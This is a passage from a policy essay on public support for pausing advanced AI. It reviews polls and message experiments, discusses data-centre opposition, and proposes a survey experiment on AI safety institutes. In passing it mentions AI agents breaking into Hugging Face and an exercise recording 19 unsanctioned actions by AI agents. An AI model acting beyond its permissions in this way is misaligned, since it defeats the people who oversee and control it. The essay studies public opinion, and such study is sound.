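In the 2022 experiments, radical tactics increased support for a movement's moderate faction, while radical aims alone did not. The campaign for a ban on superintelligence has radical aims but conventional tactics, such as bills, letters to the prime minister and magazine articles. This evidence suggests that the campaign has done little to increase public support for Dario Amodei's proposal to slow development. Legislators who have to negotiate over a bill may respond to aims more than the public does.

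Both studies also measured support for the moderates. Neither shows whether moderates help the radicals, which someone who wants a pause needs to know.

### What people say when a poll asks them

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which the advocacy group asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. When offered "an outright ban" or "no regulation", 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When offered mandatory safety and security standards or a "ban on more-powerful AI", 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. The rest in each case chose neither.

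At least 42% of these voters (63 minus 21) therefore preferred a ban to nothing but did not choose it over mandatory standards. This large gap may not reflect crowding out, because voters had to pick one policy from each pair, whereas participants in the green nudge experiments could have both. Some who chose the standards might have wanted standards now and a ban later. The wording also changed between the questions, and a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI is stricter than a ban on superintelligence. The poll does show that many people who say yes to a ban do so because they object to doing nothing, and a government could satisfy them with credible, binding standards.

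A voluntary institute is weaker than mandatory standards, so it should satisfy fewer voters. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative it offered, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. It ran the poll a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so support for a ban may be higher now.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered American voters, most of whom favoured rules on safety and data security even if these slowed development. A pause would go much further than rules that slow development as a side effect.

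People can express this kind of agreement without giving the issue much priority, so salience is a harder test. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, but people ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. AI has become more prominent since then and played some part in the American elections of November 2026, but we don't know how many voters were thinking about losing control of it.

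Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which of the four was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last overall. The method only ranks messages, so the ones about extinction could still move people somewhat. The study also did not measure what people did afterwards. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI.

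A British trial suggests the same conclusion. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100, according to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The post also reports that PauseAI's biggest protest, in London that February, drew around 300 people.

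### From data centres to a pause

Opposition to data centres has mobilised far more people than fear of extinction has, as the American ballot measures of November 2026 showed. Some campaigners hope that people who begin with a local grievance will go on to support limits on AI itself. Trippenbach and colleagues make this argument about everyday concerns in general. They think worries about jobs and children can make AI a more important political issue, and that politicians will then come under pressure to adopt measures against the larger risks as well. Their experiment tested only whether such worries make AI a more important political issue.

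There is some evidence that concern about a nearer issue can spread to others. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur, negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulating AI and reduced support for subsidies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August that responded well to a story that began with current problems, including jobs and data centres, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with future catastrophes. The groups included conservative and liberal men and women. But Engagious is a commercial message-testing firm, focus groups are small, and the aim was to build support for safety guardrails. The published summary does not mention anyone being asked to support a pause.

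In Brodeur's experiment, it also made almost no difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Supporters of an institute therefore cannot assume that its authority will make its warnings more persuasive, although an official body might do better than either.

William Lawrence's election in Michigan shows that a politician can combine support for a pause with opposition to the data centres. We can't infer from it how many of his voters wanted a pause, because they could have voted for him over the data centres alone.

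The grievance could also disappear, as the one over fallout did after 1963. A company can build its data centre in another county, pay for its own power supply or offer the town money. Residents would then have won, and development would continue. Concern about jobs may last longer, because a company cannot settle it by moving a building. However, a campaign against data centres, unlike one about chatbots and children, interferes with something a pause would also have to control.

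Pollsters could test whether protests against data centres build support for long-term measures. They could ask people about a national pause in counties where a developer has just proposed a data centre and in similar counties where none has. If the protests do build support, it should rise in the first group and remain higher after the developer leaves. If it falls back, that would suggest the protesters only wanted to stop the local data centre.

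### The missing experiment

An experiment on institutes would need only ordinary survey methods. All participants would first read the same short account of the risks of advanced AI. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to read one of six texts.

| Group | What people read next |
|---|---|
| Comparison | A paragraph about a public body that tests food |
| Institute | "The government has an institute that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities." |
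| Institute and its limits | The same, plus "It cannot stop a company from building or releasing a model." |
| Institute and a finding | The same as the second group, plus "In one exercise, its staff recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents." |
| Campaigners and the finding | The same finding, in a statement by a group that wants a pause, with no mention of the institute |
| Law | "The law requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents." |

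The paragraph about food serves the same purpose as the retirement nudge, which is to test whether any mention of a competent public body reassures people. The third group gets a correction modelled on the one that removed crowding out in the carbon tax experiment.

Next, everyone would say how far they agreed with the statement "Governments should halt the development of more capable AI until independent experts agree that it is safe to continue." Researchers could add existing items, such as those in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a seven-point scale for statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The paper averages the item on banning artificial general intelligence with one on very large data centres and one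 on sentient robots. An experiment on a pause should report each item separately, because someone might oppose sentient robots and have no view on superintelligence.

The experiment should also give participants a real opportunity to write to their representative, because that takes more effort than ticking a box. A month later, before mentioning AI, the researchers would ask them to name the country's most important problems. This would show whether reading about the institute had affected how important AI seemed to them, even after they had forgotten most of what they read.

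| Comparison | If institutes drain support | If institutes build support |
|---|---|---|
| Institute against the food body | Less support for a pause | The same or more |
| Institute with its limits against institute alone | Support recovers | Little change |
| Institute with a finding against the food body | Still less support | More support |
| Finding from the institute against finding from campaigners | The institute's version persuades fewer people | The institute's version persuades more people |
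| Law against the food body | Less support | The same or more |

The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, each of two groups needs about 15.7/*d*² people. Detecting an effect as large as the green nudge's (0.30) would take about 175 people per group, but detecting one as small as the American checklist's (0.12) would take about 1,100, or 6,600 for all six groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. A smaller experiment could miss an effect that small, so finding none would not settle the dispute.

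Researchers should also run a version with legislators' staff and campaign volunteers, since the green nudge and the voluntary programmes influenced people with policy experience as well as ordinary voters. Judging by the climate experiments, hearing about an institute will probably lower support for a pause by a few points, and adding a sentence about the institute's lack of power will probably restore most of the lost support. The effect of an alarming finding from the institute is much harder to guess, because none of the climate experiments tested a small measure that also produced bad news.
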